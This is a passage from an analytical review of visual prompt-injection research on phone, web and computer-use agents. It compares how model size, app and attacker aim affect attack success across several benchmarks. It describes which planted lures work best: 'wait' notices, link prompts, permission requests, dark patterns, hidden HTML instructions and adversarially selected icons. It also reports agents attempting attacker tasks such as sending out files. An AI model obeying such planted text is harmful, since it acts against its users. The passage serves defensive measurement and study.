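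Some of this increase may have nothing to do with reading or obeying. Without any attack, the 4B model got 90% of the real images right but only 50% of the fakes, so it leaned towards calling images real. An attack pushing it towards "fake" had to overcome that tendency. The 27B model got 80% of the real images and 88% of the fakes right, so it had no such lean. The random words, which made no claim about the image, also turned "real" answers into "fake" ones slightly more often in the larger models (20% at 27B, against 14% at 4B). That 6-point rise is much smaller than the 22-point rise for the actual attacks, so the meaning of the text probably influenced the larger models more.

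### Do these results apply to agents that act?

Someone who thinks larger models are safer can object that these tests leave out what would help a larger model resist. In the battery-life example, the user's goal gives the model a reason to ignore the review about the cart. A user who only asks what a picture shows gives the model much less guidance, and the model may even treat text in an uploaded image as part of the request, which would often be right in an ordinary chat. In many of the tests, the attack only has to produce a wrong answer, whereas an attack on a GUI agent has to make it take an action the user didn't want.

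This is a good answer to Zhu's result, where obeying meant saying hello instead of describing a tiger. It also weakens the evidence from Lee and colleagues, because most of their attacks gave the model false evidence and no instruction.

This objection is weaker against the studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Kimura and colleagues. In both, the user asked for something specific and the planted text competed with that request, so the only remaining objection is that the models took no action. The same is true of the smart-glasses study, where the user had an obvious interest in the right answer because wrong advice about stairs could cause an injury. Answers and actions are also less distinct than they sound, since a GUI agent's model produces its actions as text too. Developers might still train models to be more careful when they output commands.

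The objection does not hold for *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), which tested web agents that had a goal and acted on it. The agents had tasks such as buying flowers on sites with dark patterns, which are deceptive designs like a pre-ticked box for expensive shipping. The designs worked 44% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL 3B, 59% on 7B, 73% on 32B and 74% on 72B, while the larger models also completed more of their tasks. On clean versions of the sites, the leading agents in the study almost always completed the task and never ended up with the unwanted outcome, so ordinary mistakes don't explain their failures on the deceptive ones.

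However, dark patterns differ somewhat from visual injection. A dark pattern comes from the site's owner, who controls the whole page, whereas an injection may come from an outsider who controls only one review. An agent can also fall for a pre-ticked box because it overlooks the box, not because it obeys an instruction. A small model may avoid the unwanted shipping only because it fails at the task before reaching the checkout. Some models trained to operate screens also get worse with size, though ordinary errors may contribute to that.

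Cao and colleagues measured how often computer-use agents attempted an attacker's task and how often they completed it. On an Amazon page, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 attempted the task in 5.6% of cases and completed it in 4.4%. Its successor, Sonnet 3.7, attempted it in 47.8% and completed it in 31.7%. The newer model was no better at completing the attacks it attempted, so nearly all of the increase in completed attacks came from attempting more of them. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so the result is a warning about newer models but not direct evidence about larger ones.

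On Guo and colleagues' phone screens, where the model has a goal and must act, attack success falls as model size increases, but it could still rise with size before it falls. Any rise due to better reading would more likely appear below 8B, the smallest size they tested. Between 8B and 32B, reading has little room to improve and a single action is easy to carry out, so the benchmark mostly measures whether the model follows the planted text. Guo and colleagues suggest that strong instruction-following can become a weakness when planted text resembles helpful guidance, but within Qwen3-VL, the 32B model followed such text no more often than the 8B model.

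### How to measure the three steps

*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the experiment that would settle this, although it did not compare model sizes within a family. The study planted commands in documents and gave six models each document both as text and as page images. Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed a command to add a marker to its answer 74% of the time in text and 5% of the time in images. Poor reading can't fully explain such differences, because models could often transcribe and identify the image commands they had not obeyed. They also obeyed more often when the user authorised the command, even though the page was the same.

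A version for phone agents could test the four dense Qwen3-VL models, from 2B to 32B, on the same screenshots. Each screenshot would need a copy without the injection and a specific user goal. The tasks should take several steps so that a model has a real chance of failing to carry out the attack.

- **Reading:** Ask the model to transcribe the whole screen, without pointing out the planted text, and check whether that text appears correctly. This gives an upper limit, because a model may overlook text during a task that it can transcribe when asked.
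- **Following:** On the screens where the model can read the planted text, count how often it starts on the attacker's action, and subtract how often it does the same thing on the clean copy.
- **Carrying out:** Remove the planted text and have the user request the attacker's action directly. The completion rate shows whether the model is able to do it.

The researchers should compare how often the models follow injected instructions using only screens that all four can read. A small model may read only the largest and plainest text, while a large one also reads smaller, less plain text, and the two kinds of text may not be equally persuasive. The researchers should also run the full attack and compare its success rate with the product of the three measurements. A large mismatch would mean that at least one measurement doesn't reflect what the model does during a real task.

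An easier check would be to repeat an existing benchmark with the planted text in larger type. Liu and colleagues found that larger type alone could raise the success rate of one attack on Qwen3-VL-8B by more than 25 points. If poor reading protects the 2B and 4B models, larger type should raise attack success rates against them much more than against the 32B model.

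## The case that the application and the attacker's aim matter more than model size

Guo and colleagues compare attack success rates and conclude that the choice of model matters less than the app or the attacker's aim. They report that success rates differ by about 6 percentage points between sizes of Qwen3-VL, about 23 between apps and about 82 between attack intents. In one comparison, attacks that try to make Qwen3-VL 32B wait succeed 62% of the time, while attacks that try to make the much smaller 8B model go back to the previous screen succeed 6% of the time. The larger model fails more often here because the attacker's aim is different.

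That order is probably right for their benchmark, but they measured the three gaps in different ways. Other benchmarks also suggest that "the app" covers several factors, including what the user asked for and how the planted text reaches the agent.

### What the attacker wants

| What the attacker wants the agent to do | Group | 8B | 30B-A3B | 32B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
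| Wait | Lure | 74% | 68% | 62% | 72% |
| Type an answer | Lure | 46% | 37% | 45% | 42% |
| Open a link | Lure | 42% | 42% | 34% | 40% |
| End the task | Redirection | 36% | 24% | 30% | 26% |
| Grant a permission | Redirection | 19% | 22% | 8% | 20% |
| Enter text in a field | Unusual interaction | 23% | 17% | 15% | 19% |
| Swipe | Lure | 17% | 8% | 8% | 18% |
| Tap a different item | Redirection | 17% | 16% | 13% | 17% |
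| Follow an account | Redirection | 21% | 18% | 15% | 17% |
| Long-press | Unusual interaction | 12% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Go back | Unusual interaction | 6% | 8% | 6% | 8% |

The averages also include GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4.5V. Guo and colleagues sort the eleven intents into three tiers and propose a different mechanism for each.

The lures that make an agent wait read like routine guidance, such as a notice that a page is still loading. An agent should wait when such a notice is real, so the attack exploits a normally useful habit. In a redirection, the attacker's action competes with the user's. Both may be taps on the same screen, and the attack works if the model loses track of which item the user meant, but the user's goal still makes the right choice more likely. The last group asks for actions that reviews and comments rarely give anyone a reason to take, such as long-pressing an item,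 so the attacker has no ordinary-looking text to imitate.

These groups are less distinct in their success rates than in their proposed mechanisms. Swiping is grouped with the lures but averages only 18%, with 50% in GPT-4o-mini and an average of 10% in the other four models. Entering text is in the bottom group but slightly outperforms two of the redirections. The lures have the highest average in all five models, but the order of the other two groups is reversed in GPT-4o-mini.

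The explanation for the text-entry intent is also incomplete. Guo and colleagues attribute its low rate to the scarcity of fields that an agent can write in. Scarcity explains why the benchmark has only 47 such samples, but less clearly why those attacks would fail.

The kind of action explains only part of the difference between intents. Five of the intents require just a tap, yet their average success rates range from 14% for a long press to 40% for opening a link. The models can tap equally well in all five cases, so the gap probably comes from the reasons given in the planted text.

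Guo and colleagues replaced their tailored text with a fixed template that turned each intent into a generic instruction. The attack success rate fell from 33% to 21% against GPT-4o-mini and from 24% to 10% against Qwen3-VL 32B. The team thinks the templates looked like system banners, which seem out of place in a review. The two versions used different samples in different numbers, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but sounding like an instruction is evidently not enough. Among the tailored attacks, however, ratings of how realistic each screenshot looked had almost no correlation with success (−0.03), so fitting in may help only up to a point.

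### Where the text appears

| App | Samples | 8B | 32B | Change in points | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 59 | 47.5% | 39.0% | −8.5 | 43% |
| X | 117 | 39.3% | 24.8% | −14.5 | 35% |
| Facebook | 131 | 29.0% | 27.5% | −1.5 | 30% |
| Temu | 136 | 31.6% | 25.0% | −6.6 | 30% |
| Shop | 85 | 27.1% | 25.9% | −1.2 | 25% |
| Instagram | 129 | 23.3% | 21.7% | −1.6 | 25% |
| Telegram | 99 | 24.2% | 22.2% | −2.0 | 25% |
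| Spotify | 123 | 25.2% | 20.3% | −4.9 | 24% |
| WhatsApp | 97 | 23.7% | 18.6% | −5.1 | 21% |
| TikTok | 135 | 25.9% | 13.3% | −12.6 | 20% |

The 32B model does worse on Amazon than the 8B model does on eight of the other nine apps.

Guo and colleagues explain the order by how much of the screen ordinary users can write on. Amazon, X, Facebook and Temu show large cards of user-generated content, and all four average 30% or more. WhatsApp, Telegram, TikTok and Spotify mostly show chat bubbles, short captions or media players, which leave an attacker less space. A large card presumably has room for fuller, more natural-sounding text, and it may also look more worth tapping.

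This is plausible, but the team reports no measurements of how much of each app's screen users control. Instagram doesn't fit especially well, because its photos gave the team extra places to plant text, as TikTok's videos did, yet both apps are below the overall average. If user-controlled content matters, the effect may depend on the kind of content rather than the number of places to plant text.

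Agents should also encounter attacks more often in apps where users can write on more of the screen. ASR leaves this out because it counts only screens that already contain the planted text. An app full of strangers' reviews gives attackers more chances, and perhaps better ones, so the real difference in risk between apps could be larger than the table shows.

Amazon has the fewest samples, and they cover only 7 of the 11 intents. If the missing four are the least successful, Amazon's lead could partly reflect an easier mix of attacks. That can't easily explain the whole difference. The seven most successful intents average about 34% across the five models when weighted equally, which is still about 9 points below Amazon's 43%. An unequal mix with many "wait" lures could close more of the gap.

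The bigger problem is that Guo and colleagues used at most ten original screenshots per app. If the samples were independent, differences between apps as large as those for the 8B model would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But many samples share a screenshot. If that makes the standard errors 1.9 times as large, the increase Miller found in a multilingual maths test, the differences between apps are no larger than chance would produce. The differences between the attacker's intents remain far larger than chance would produce, even after the same correction.

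### Comparing the three gaps

The 82-point gap between intents is the difference between the most extreme results for single models. GPT-4o-mini fell for 88% of the "wait" lures, and the lowest rate for any model and intent was 6%. The 23-point gap between apps is a difference between averages over five models. The gap between intents is 64 points if it is also calculated from averages, and the gap between apps is 34 points if it is calculated from single-model results, from the 8B model on Amazon to the 32B model on TikTok.

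The gap between the highest and lowest values also tends to grow with the number of categories, even when the underlying spread is the same. For values that follow a bell curve, the expected gap is about 1.8 times as wide with ten categories as with three. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the mean, largely avoids this problem.

| What varies | Categories | Gap between highest and lowest | Standard deviation | Gap without the top category | Standard deviation without it |
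|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL size | 3 | 6 | 2.5 | n/a | n/a |
| App | 10 | 23 | 6.5 | 15 (without Amazon) | 4.4 |
| Attack intent | 11 | 64 | 17 | 34 (without "wait") | 10 |

All the gaps and standard deviations are in percentage points. On every measure, intents differ the most, followed by apps and then model sizes. Dropping the "wait" intent nearly halves the gap between intents, but the remaining intents still differ more than the apps do. Without Amazon, the apps differ by only a little more than the model sizes, and some of that difference will be sampling noise.

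None of the three factors comes close to determining whether a particular attack works. With an overall success rate of *p*, the outcomes of individual attacks have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the share that a factor accounts for is approximately

$$\text{share} = \frac{(\text{standard deviation of the category averages})^2}{p(1-p)}$$

With *p* at about 0.27, intent accounts for roughly 15% of the variation, app for 2%, and model size within Qwen3-VL for about 0.3%. The rest comes from differences between individual screens and planted texts, from combinations of factors, and from chance. Two attacks with the same aim can therefore differ greatly even if intent matters most.

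These shares also depend on which models, apps and intents the team chose. Adding the 2B model or the 235B-A22B model might have widened the gap between sizes, and leaving out the "wait" intent would have narrowed the gap between aims. The figures cover ten popular apps, eleven intents and three models from the middle of one family, so they can't establish that size is a minor factor everywhere.

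### Where the larger model helps

The benefit of moving from 8B to 32B appears to vary widely by application. The larger model's rate is 13 to 15 points lower on X and TikTok, but less than 2 points lower on Facebook, Shop and Instagram. In total, the 32B model fell for about 66 fewer attacks, and X and TikTok account for 34 of those.

Sampling noise could explain why size appears to help on X and not on Facebook. With about 110 samples per app, the standard error of each app's gain is nearly 6 points if the two models' results are independent, and about 4 if their correlation is 0.5. The ten gains have a standard deviation of less than 5 points. A true gain of about 6 points in every app, plus noise, would produce similar results.

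The attack success rate drops most between the smaller and larger model for "wait" lures (12 percentage points) and permission requests (11 points), and it doesn't change for "go back". In relative terms, the larger model fell for fewer than half as many permission requests but only about a sixth fewer "wait" lures. If that difference holds up in a larger sample, it supports the idea that larger models keep better track of the user's goal. A larger model that still waits when it reads an on-screen instruction to wait may be doing what its developers trained it to do.

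### The same platform can be safe or dangerous

Cao and colleagues tested agents on imitations of five platforms and found that attack success rates varied widely by platform. Claude Sonnet 3.5, running in Anthropic's computer-use framework, completed none of the attacks on the BBC news site and 51% of those on Messenger.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
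| Sonnet 3.5, computer use | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Sonnet 3.7, computer use | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Sonnet 3.7, browser use | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser use | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

The percentages are the share of attacks completed, averaged over three runs. The differences between platforms are much larger than those between apps in Guo and colleagues' benchmark, but no single platform stands out as the dangerous one. In the computer-use framework, both Sonnet models did worse on Email than on Amazon. In the browser-use framework, where the agent works only with web pages, all six models did worse on Amazon. Sonnet 3.7 was tested in both frameworks, and the share of attacks completed against it on the BBC site was 17% with computer use and 97% with browser use.

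Several things changed along with the framework. The computer-use agents had Anthropic's extra layer of defence, and their attackers mostly wanted files on the user's computer, while the browser agents' attackers wanted files in an online drive. The attack arrived in a pop-up on Amazon, Booking and the BBC site, and as a message or an email on the other two platforms. The user's request also varied by platform, from buying glasses to summarising the news or replying to messages. Cao and colleagues attribute the low BBC rates in the computer-use framework partly to the request, since summarising the news gives an agent no reason to open local files, and partly to the pop-up, which is unusual on a news site.

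A smaller experiment on the email platform varied the user's request but kept the model and types of attack the same. It ran ten attacks three times each for both requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 29 of 30 runs (97%) when the user had asked it to reply to emails, and in 5 of 30 (17%) when the user had asked for a summary. Cao and colleagues argue that an instruction to send something seems more reasonable to an agent that is already writing replies. If they are right, the attacker's aim matters mainly through how well it fits the user's request. Guo and colleagues' benchmark can't measure this effect because its requests are always vague.

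### Newer benchmarks for phones

*DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested a subtler kind of attack on phone agents. The user asks the agent to choose an item from a list, such as the cheapest hotel, and the attacker tries to steer it towards a particular item. An attack counts as successful only if the agent picks the attacker's item on the altered screen but not in a matching run on the clean screen. This rules out most coincidental successes, which Guo and colleagues could not do.

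The same strong attack on the same agent rarely worked in some of the seven commercial apps and nearly always worked in others. Foodpanda was consistently vulnerable, while Booking and Tripadvisor mostly were not. Changing the model or the agent framework rarely altered this pattern. This is good independent evidence that the app matters, although Booking's rates were far below the 75% to 98% that Cao and colleagues found when they tested browser agents on it. A user can infer little about the risk from an app's name without some idea of the task and of where the attacker's text appears.

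Under attack, agents usually still chose correctly when the user asked for an item by name, but they made many more wrong choices in the attacker's favour when the user wanted the cheapest or best-rated option. Finding that option requires comparing prices or ratings across the whole list, and Hu and colleagues found that the attacks made agents search and filter less before choosing.

The attacker's aim in this benchmark is always to get one item chosen, yet success rates varied widely with the wording. Against one agent framework running Qwen3-VL 32B, the simplest attack worked 11% of the time and the strongest 52%. An attacker's wording can thus matter as much as the aim. Under one strong attack, the success rate was 50% for Qwen3-VL and 4% for GPT-5.2, which contradicts the general claim that the model is the weakest factor. Guo and colleagues' five models happened to be much more alike.

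In *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 142 attack tasks in 13 real Android apps and sorted them by how the text reached the agent and what harm the attacker intended. Text in the output of software tools was the least effective for all six agents, while emails and direct messages worked well against the general-purpose models. Attacks that disrupted the user's work, fabricated content or disclosed private information mostly succeeded more often than those that endangered someone's safety or spread harmful material. The team suggests that the successful instructions resemble ordinary work, which is similar to Guo and colleagues' explanation for lures.

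The model also made a sizeable difference here, with overall attack success rates ranging from 40% to 67%. These rates count partial successes and leave out runs in which the agent never reached the planted text. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable at 67%, compared with 58% for the lighter Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on. With about 130 tasks per model, that 9-point gap could be chance, and Google doesn't publish the models' sizes. Still, the results don't show the stronger model resisting better.

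### Injections on real web pages

Researchers created all of these attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) looked for instructions that other people had already planted on the web, and confirmed about 15,000 on 11,700 pages. In the part of the data that best represents the public web, site operators had written 81% of the instructions, and only 2% came from users' comments and posts. The search covered text on public pages, so it would have missed instructions planted in images or behind a login, and it is weak evidence of how common such attacks are inside phone apps.

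The team then took 100 of these instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML code, the full server response, and a "snapshot" (a structured text outline of the page, not a picture). The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML, 1.1% with snapshots and 0.2% with full server responses. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that the form of the page matters more than model size alone.

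Their explanation is that most of the instructions were hidden from human readers, for example in code comments. In HTML, the model can see that the text is in an odd place. Converting the page to plain text removes that clue, so the instruction looks like part of the article.

The comparison with size is less convincing. Models of up to 8B parameters followed 4.2% of the attacker's instructions, medium-sized models 0.6% and large ones 1.2%, so the gap between sizes is about as wide as the gap between forms. The three small models accounted for roughly 50 of the 80 or so successful attacks. Some models also couldn't handle the long HTML pages and server responses, which led to errors in 20% and 26% of those runs. These errors kept the agents from obeying the attacker, but they don't show that the agents resisted. Plain text and snapshots caused few errors, and the gap between those two forms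 is 2.8 points, slightly smaller than the gap between small models and either of the larger groups.

The size groups mix models from different developers, and the smallest model has only 0.8B parameters, so this isn't a clean test of size. It also tests text summarising, and an agent that works from screenshots would never see most of these instructions. Screenshot agents may still resist injection better when their input preserves clues about where each piece of text came from. A screenshot keeps some of those clues in its layout, but less explicitly than HTML does.

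### What the person running the agent can choose

Model size can still be the most useful factor to act on, even if its effect is small, because the person running an agent chooses the model. The user's task largely determines the app, and the attacker chooses the aim. In Guo and colleagues' benchmark, the 32B model did better than the 8B model in every app and on ten of the eleven attacker intents, and tied on the eleventh, so its advantage holds despite the larger differences between apps and between intents.

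The application and the attacker's aim can easily erase the larger model's advantage. The benchmark gives most attacker intents about equal weight, which real attackers have no reason to do. If attackers all switched to link lures, the 32B model would fail 34% of the time, more than the 8B model's 28.9% on the benchmark's usual mix. Someone who upgraded the model and then saw more successful attacks might wrongly blame the upgrade.

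Success rates also don't measure damage. The benchmark counts an unnecessary wait, which wastes some of the user's time, the same as a granted permission, which might expose private data. The most successful aim is probably among the least harmful, so the 32B model's 8% on permission requests may matter more to a user than its 62% on "wait" lures. Attacks that get the agent to open a link are especially worrying because they often succeed and could cause serious harm.

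The attacker's aim and the app also affect how well a filter outside the agent would work. Guo and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL 8B to judge whether each screenshot was authentic. It flagged 70% of the "wait" lures but only 46% of the link lures, and it wrongly flagged 36% of the clean screenshots. On Spotify it flagged 74% of the attacked screens and 70% of the clean ones, so its warnings there barely distinguished the two. On Amazon it flagged no clean screens but missed more than half of the attacks.

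## Whether size adds resistance to attack or only reduces ordinary mistakes

Larger models make fewer mistakes even on screens that nobody has tampered with. A small model that often taps the wrong thing will sometimes tap a planted review by accident, so a larger model could have a lower attack success rate without being any better at resisting attacks. In that case, increasing model size would stop helping once models rarely misclick, and deliberate attacks would work about as well as before.

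Guo and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often against Qwen3-VL 32B than against the 8B model. They acknowledge that without tests on screens without the planted text, they can't separate failures caused by that text from ordinary errors.

Their results allow a partial check, because a stray tap can match the attacker's aim only for the five attack intents that require a tap. Between 8B and 32B, the success rate falls by an average of about 6 points both for those five intents and for the other six, such as waiting or ending the task. Stray taps therefore probably don't explain the larger model's advantage. Other ordinary mistakes might, since a model that scrolls when it doesn't need to will sometimes match the "swipe" intent.

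### Weak models can also look safer than they are

*Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classified each action as correct, distracted or invalid. On web pages with a distracting pop-up, Qwen-VL-Chat, an early 7B model, followed the pop-up only 16% of the time, but 84% of its actions were invalid and almost none were correct. When the researchers gave it a list of the available actions, its invalid actions fell to 5% and it followed the pop-up 76% of the time.

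The list may have steered models toward the pop-up as well as helping them produce valid actions. GPT-4o produced few invalid actions even without the list, but its rate of following the pop-up rose from 7% to 26% when the list was added.

In tests on real Android apps, Chen and colleagues found that MAI-UI-8B, a model built to operate screens, never reached the planted text in 53 of 142 tasks, compared with 12 for Gemini 3 Pro. Counting those failures as resistance would give MAI-UI-8B an attack success rate of 25%. Chen and colleagues exclude them, which gives 40%, still the lowest of the six agents they compared. They attribute this low rate partly to failed runs, but they had already excluded the runs that never reached the text. Those failures could lower the rate only indirectly, for instance if the attacks the model did reach were weaker than the ones it missed.

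Ordinary mistakes raise the attack success rate when any wrong click counts as a success, but tend to lower it when the agent has to complete the attacker's task.

### An experiment with harmless icons

The planted-icon test by Yang and colleagues provides the best evidence for separating ordinary mistakes from the effect of an attack across model sizes. It counts only screens that a model got right without the icons. They tested 19 models from eight families on 885 screenshots from phones, desktops and websites, each with an instruction to click one element. They kept only screenshots on which two models built to operate screens, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GUI-Owl-7B, had clicked the right element.

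For each screenshot, an AI model suggested distracting icons, and software pasted in similar ones from a large collection of real interface elements, rejecting any that substantially covered the target or looked too much like it. The search kept the most promising version of the screen and added to it, for up to five rounds of three tries each. The team ran one search against UI-TARS-1.5-7B and another against GUI-Owl-7B, then tested both sets of icons on the other models. The two sets produced similar results.

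As a control, the team also pasted random icons in random places. Misses that occur even with random icons are clutter errors, caused by a busier screen or the model's unreliable clicks. Misses that occur only with the selected icons are attack-specific errors.

The study measures both misses and clicks on a planted icon, and one model can miss more often than another without clicking planted icons more often. With the icons selected against UI-TARS, UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed the target on 33% of screens and GUI-Owl-7B missed it on 52%. The two models clicked a planted icon about equally often, on 24% and 23% of screens, because GUI-Owl's extra misses landed elsewhere. With the other set of icons, GUI-Owl clicked planted icons more often by 6 percentage points, while the gap in misses was 17 points.

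Random icons made UI-TARS miss the target on 8% of screens and GUI-Owl on 23%, but the models almost never clicked the random icons. With selected icons, the two models missed the target without clicking a selected icon on similar shares of screens (9% and 28%). Subtracting the miss rate with random icons from the miss rate with selected icons therefore seems a reasonable way to estimate attack-specific errors.

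### How much of the gain is specific to the attack

| Qwen3-VL model | Correct on clean screens | Missed with selected icons | Missed with random icons | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 89.7% | 38.5% | 13.9% | 24.7 |
| 4B | 94.9% | 31.2% | 8.1% | 23.1 |
| 8B | 96.6% | 31.7% | 8.4% | 23.3 |
| 32B | 96.7% | 25.5% | 5.5% | 20.0 |

The selected-icon column shows how often each model missed at least once in up to 15 tries with the icons selected against UI-TARS. The rates are nearly the same with the other set.

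If *A* is the miss rate with selected icons and *R* the rate with random icons, the improvement from 2B to 32B splits into two parts, in percentage points:

$$\underbrace{A_{2B}-A_{32B}}_{13.1} = \underbrace{R_{2B}-R_{32B}}_{8.4} + \underbrace{(A_{2B}-R_{2B})-(A_{32B}-R_{32B})}_{4.7}$$

About 8 of the 13 points also appear with random icons, so only about 5 are specific to the attack. Increasing model size from 2B to 32B parameters reduces errors caused by clutter by about 60%, but reduces attack-specific errors by only about 20%.

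Subtracting *R* from *A* slightly understates the larger model's resistance, because selected icons can't add a miss on a screen the model already misses because of clutter. If the selected icons cause a miss on every screen where the random ones do, they also cause misses on a share (*A* − *R*)/(1 − *R*) of the remaining screens. That share falls by about a quarter, from 29% at 2B to 21% at 32B, which is still a much smaller drop than the one in clutter errors.

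The step from 8B to 32B is more relevant to Guo and colleagues' results. The miss rate falls by 6 points over that step, about 3 in each part. A bigger vision encoder probably isn't the cause of the drop, because the encoder grows only between 4B and 8B, where the miss rate doesn't improve.

The total fall from 2B to 32B is far too large to be due to chance, but the part specific to attacks is much less certain. Its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 10 points if the four rates are treated as independent. Every model saw largely the same screens, so a paired analysis would probably narrow this range.

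The pattern is similar for irrelevant text. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added distracting material, but no attacks, to questions for the Qwen3 text models and measured how much each model's score dropped. Larger models generally lost less, but most of the improvement came between 4B and 8B, and the 14B and 32B models performed almost identically.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

The random icons are only an approximate control. To match the selected icons, Yang and colleagues used 15 random icons in total, which could run out after as few as five tries. The search for selected icons had up to 15 tries and left icons from earlier rounds on the screen. The control gave the models fewer chances to fail and probably less crowded screens, so it may understate the errors caused by clutter alone. If heavier clutter would have hurt the 2B model most, less than 5 points of its disadvantage are specific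 to the attack.

Models can also change their answers when nothing on the screen has changed. The team selected only screenshots that GUI-Owl-7B got right, 885 in all, but in one later run it got only 95.6% of the clean versions right. A model with a 1% chance of missing a clean target on each try would miss at least once in 15 independent tries about 14% of the time.

Testing only the screens a model first got right makes this unreliability look like vulnerability. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) altered the styling and button order of web pages without trying to mislead the models. Of 4,680 predictions, 378 changed from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right. A test limited to initially correct answers would have recorded the 378 failures and none of the improvements. The obvious extra control is to show each model the same clean screen 15 times.

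Each model has its own set of eligible screens, which creates a bias in the other direction too. The 2B model got about 10% of the clean screens wrong and the 32B model about 3%. The screens the 2B model got wrong are presumably hard ones, so excluding them meant it was tested with the icons on an easier set, and the table may understate its disadvantage. Scoring all four models only on screens they all get right would remove this bias.

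### Models trained to operate screens

Guo and colleagues tested general-purpose models but not models fine-tuned (trained further) to operate screens. Yang and colleagues tested five families of these fine-tuned models in more than one size. The selected-icon rates below are averages over the two sets of icons.

| Model | Fine-tuned from | Missed with selected icons | Missed with random icons | Difference in points |
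|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA 7B | Qwen2.5-VL | 51.7% | 23.4% | 28.3 |
| OpenCUA 32B | Qwen2.5-VL | 57.7% | 29.3% | 28.4 |
| GUI-Owl 7B | Qwen2.5-VL | 51.3% | 23.4% | 27.9 |
| GUI-Owl 32B | Qwen2.5-VL | 48.3% | 14.2% | 34.2 |
| EvoCUA 8B | Qwen3-VL | 40.0% | 17.3% | 22.7 |
| EvoCUA 32B | Qwen3-VL | 38.1% | 13.8% | 24.3 |
| UI-Venus-1.5 2B | Qwen3-VL | 35.7% | 17.0% | 18.7 |
| UI-Venus-1.5 8B | Qwen3-VL | 31.9% | 8.9% | 23.0 |
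| GUI-Owl-1.5 2B | Qwen3-VL | 42.0% | 21.9% | 20.1 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 4B | Qwen3-VL | 35.4% | 10.1% | 25.3 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 8B | Qwen3-VL | 28.9% | 7.6% | 21.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 32B | Qwen3-VL | 29.3% | 8.1% | 21.2 |

The larger OpenCUA model does worse than the smaller one, and the larger GUI-Owl and EvoCUA models do only 2 or 3 points better. In Yang and colleagues' own figures, GUI-Owl-1.5 improves a lot between 2B and 8B, then stays level up to 32B, although they call this trend "reversed".

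In all five families, the difference in errors between selected and random icons is at least as large for the largest model as for the smallest. Where size helps these models, it seems to do so by reducing errors caused by clutter. Adjusting for screens where clutter already causes an error changes this result only slightly. From the smallest model to the largest, attack-specific errors then rise by 1 to 3 points in four families and fall by less than 3 points in GUI-Owl-1.5.

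OpenCUA's full 6-point deterioration also appears with random icons, and its 32B model got slightly fewer clean screens right than its 7B model (about 88% against 90%). The 32B model seems to be worse at clicking the right thing in general, with no sign that it is more vulnerable to the attack in particular. GUI-Owl's 32B model, by contrast, made 9 points fewer clutter errors than its 7B model but 6 points more attack-specific errors. That increase is about twice its standard error, and the changes in the other families are small enough to be noise.

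GUI-Owl-1.5 and EvoCUA are both built from Qwen3-VL, and both compare less well with it at the larger size. At 8B, GUI-Owl-1.5 missed slightly less often than Qwen3-VL (29% against 32%), but at 32B it missed more often (29% against 25%). EvoCUA was 8 points worse than Qwen3-VL at 8B and 13 points worse at 32B. The fine-tuning seems to have cancelled some of the benefit of a larger base model.

The same comparison isn't possible for the older families. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B clicked the right element on 11% of clean screens, but Wang and colleagues found that it succeeded 87% of the time when the instruction named the target directly. The 11% probably reflects a problem with the setup, such as the format of the click coordinates, so the model's miss rate under attack (87% to 89%) is weak evidence about its resistance.

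EvoCUA-32B also shows why general competence should not be used as a measure of resistance. In March 2026 it ranked first among open-source agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, yet the selected icons misled it much more often than they misled Qwen3-VL 32B. Success on OSWorld depends on planning and recovering from mistakes over many steps, whereas the icon test allows only one click.

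### Is over-specialisation the cause?

Yang and colleagues suggest that training heavily on screens teaches models to rely on local visual patterns, such as an icon's shape and its distance from the expected target. The selected icons exploit these patterns, and a larger model may learn them more thoroughly. The team did not test this explanation.

This explanation fits GUI-Owl, whose attack-specific errors increased with size, but it fits OpenCUA poorly, because relying on such patterns should increase the effectiveness of the selected icons more than that of random ones.

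Wang and colleagues' comparison comes closer to a test, although it had no attacker and only one model size. They compared three 7B models that shared the Qwen2.5-VL base but differed in later training. On 390 web-page tasks, they gave each model instructions that either named the target or described its position, such as "the button above" another element.

| Model | Later training | Correct when named | Correct when described by position |
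|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 86.9% | 45.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | About 50 billion tokens, mostly on screens | 91.0% | 35.0% |
| GTA1-7B | UI-TARS-1.5 plus reinforcement learning on clicks | 92.8% | 65.8% |

UI-TARS became better at finding named elements but worse at working out where elements are relative to each other, a trade-off that over-specialisation should produce. But GTA1 received even more training on screens and did best on both measures. If specialisation does cause the trade-off, the kind of training matters as well as the amount.

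Wang and colleagues also trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B further on altered web pages. Its performance fell, and it fell more with 25,000 examples than with 6,500. However, they adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters, and training more of them might have produced a different result.

*RiskWebWorld* (2026), a benchmark of agents that investigate risks in online commerce, similarly suggests that specialist models fail on ordinary tasks because they learn to depend on familiar prompts and interface conventions. One specialist built from Qwen3-VL-30B did well with the prompt format from its training but much worse when the format changed. This is also a hypothesis about specialist training in general, and it does not involve planted icons.

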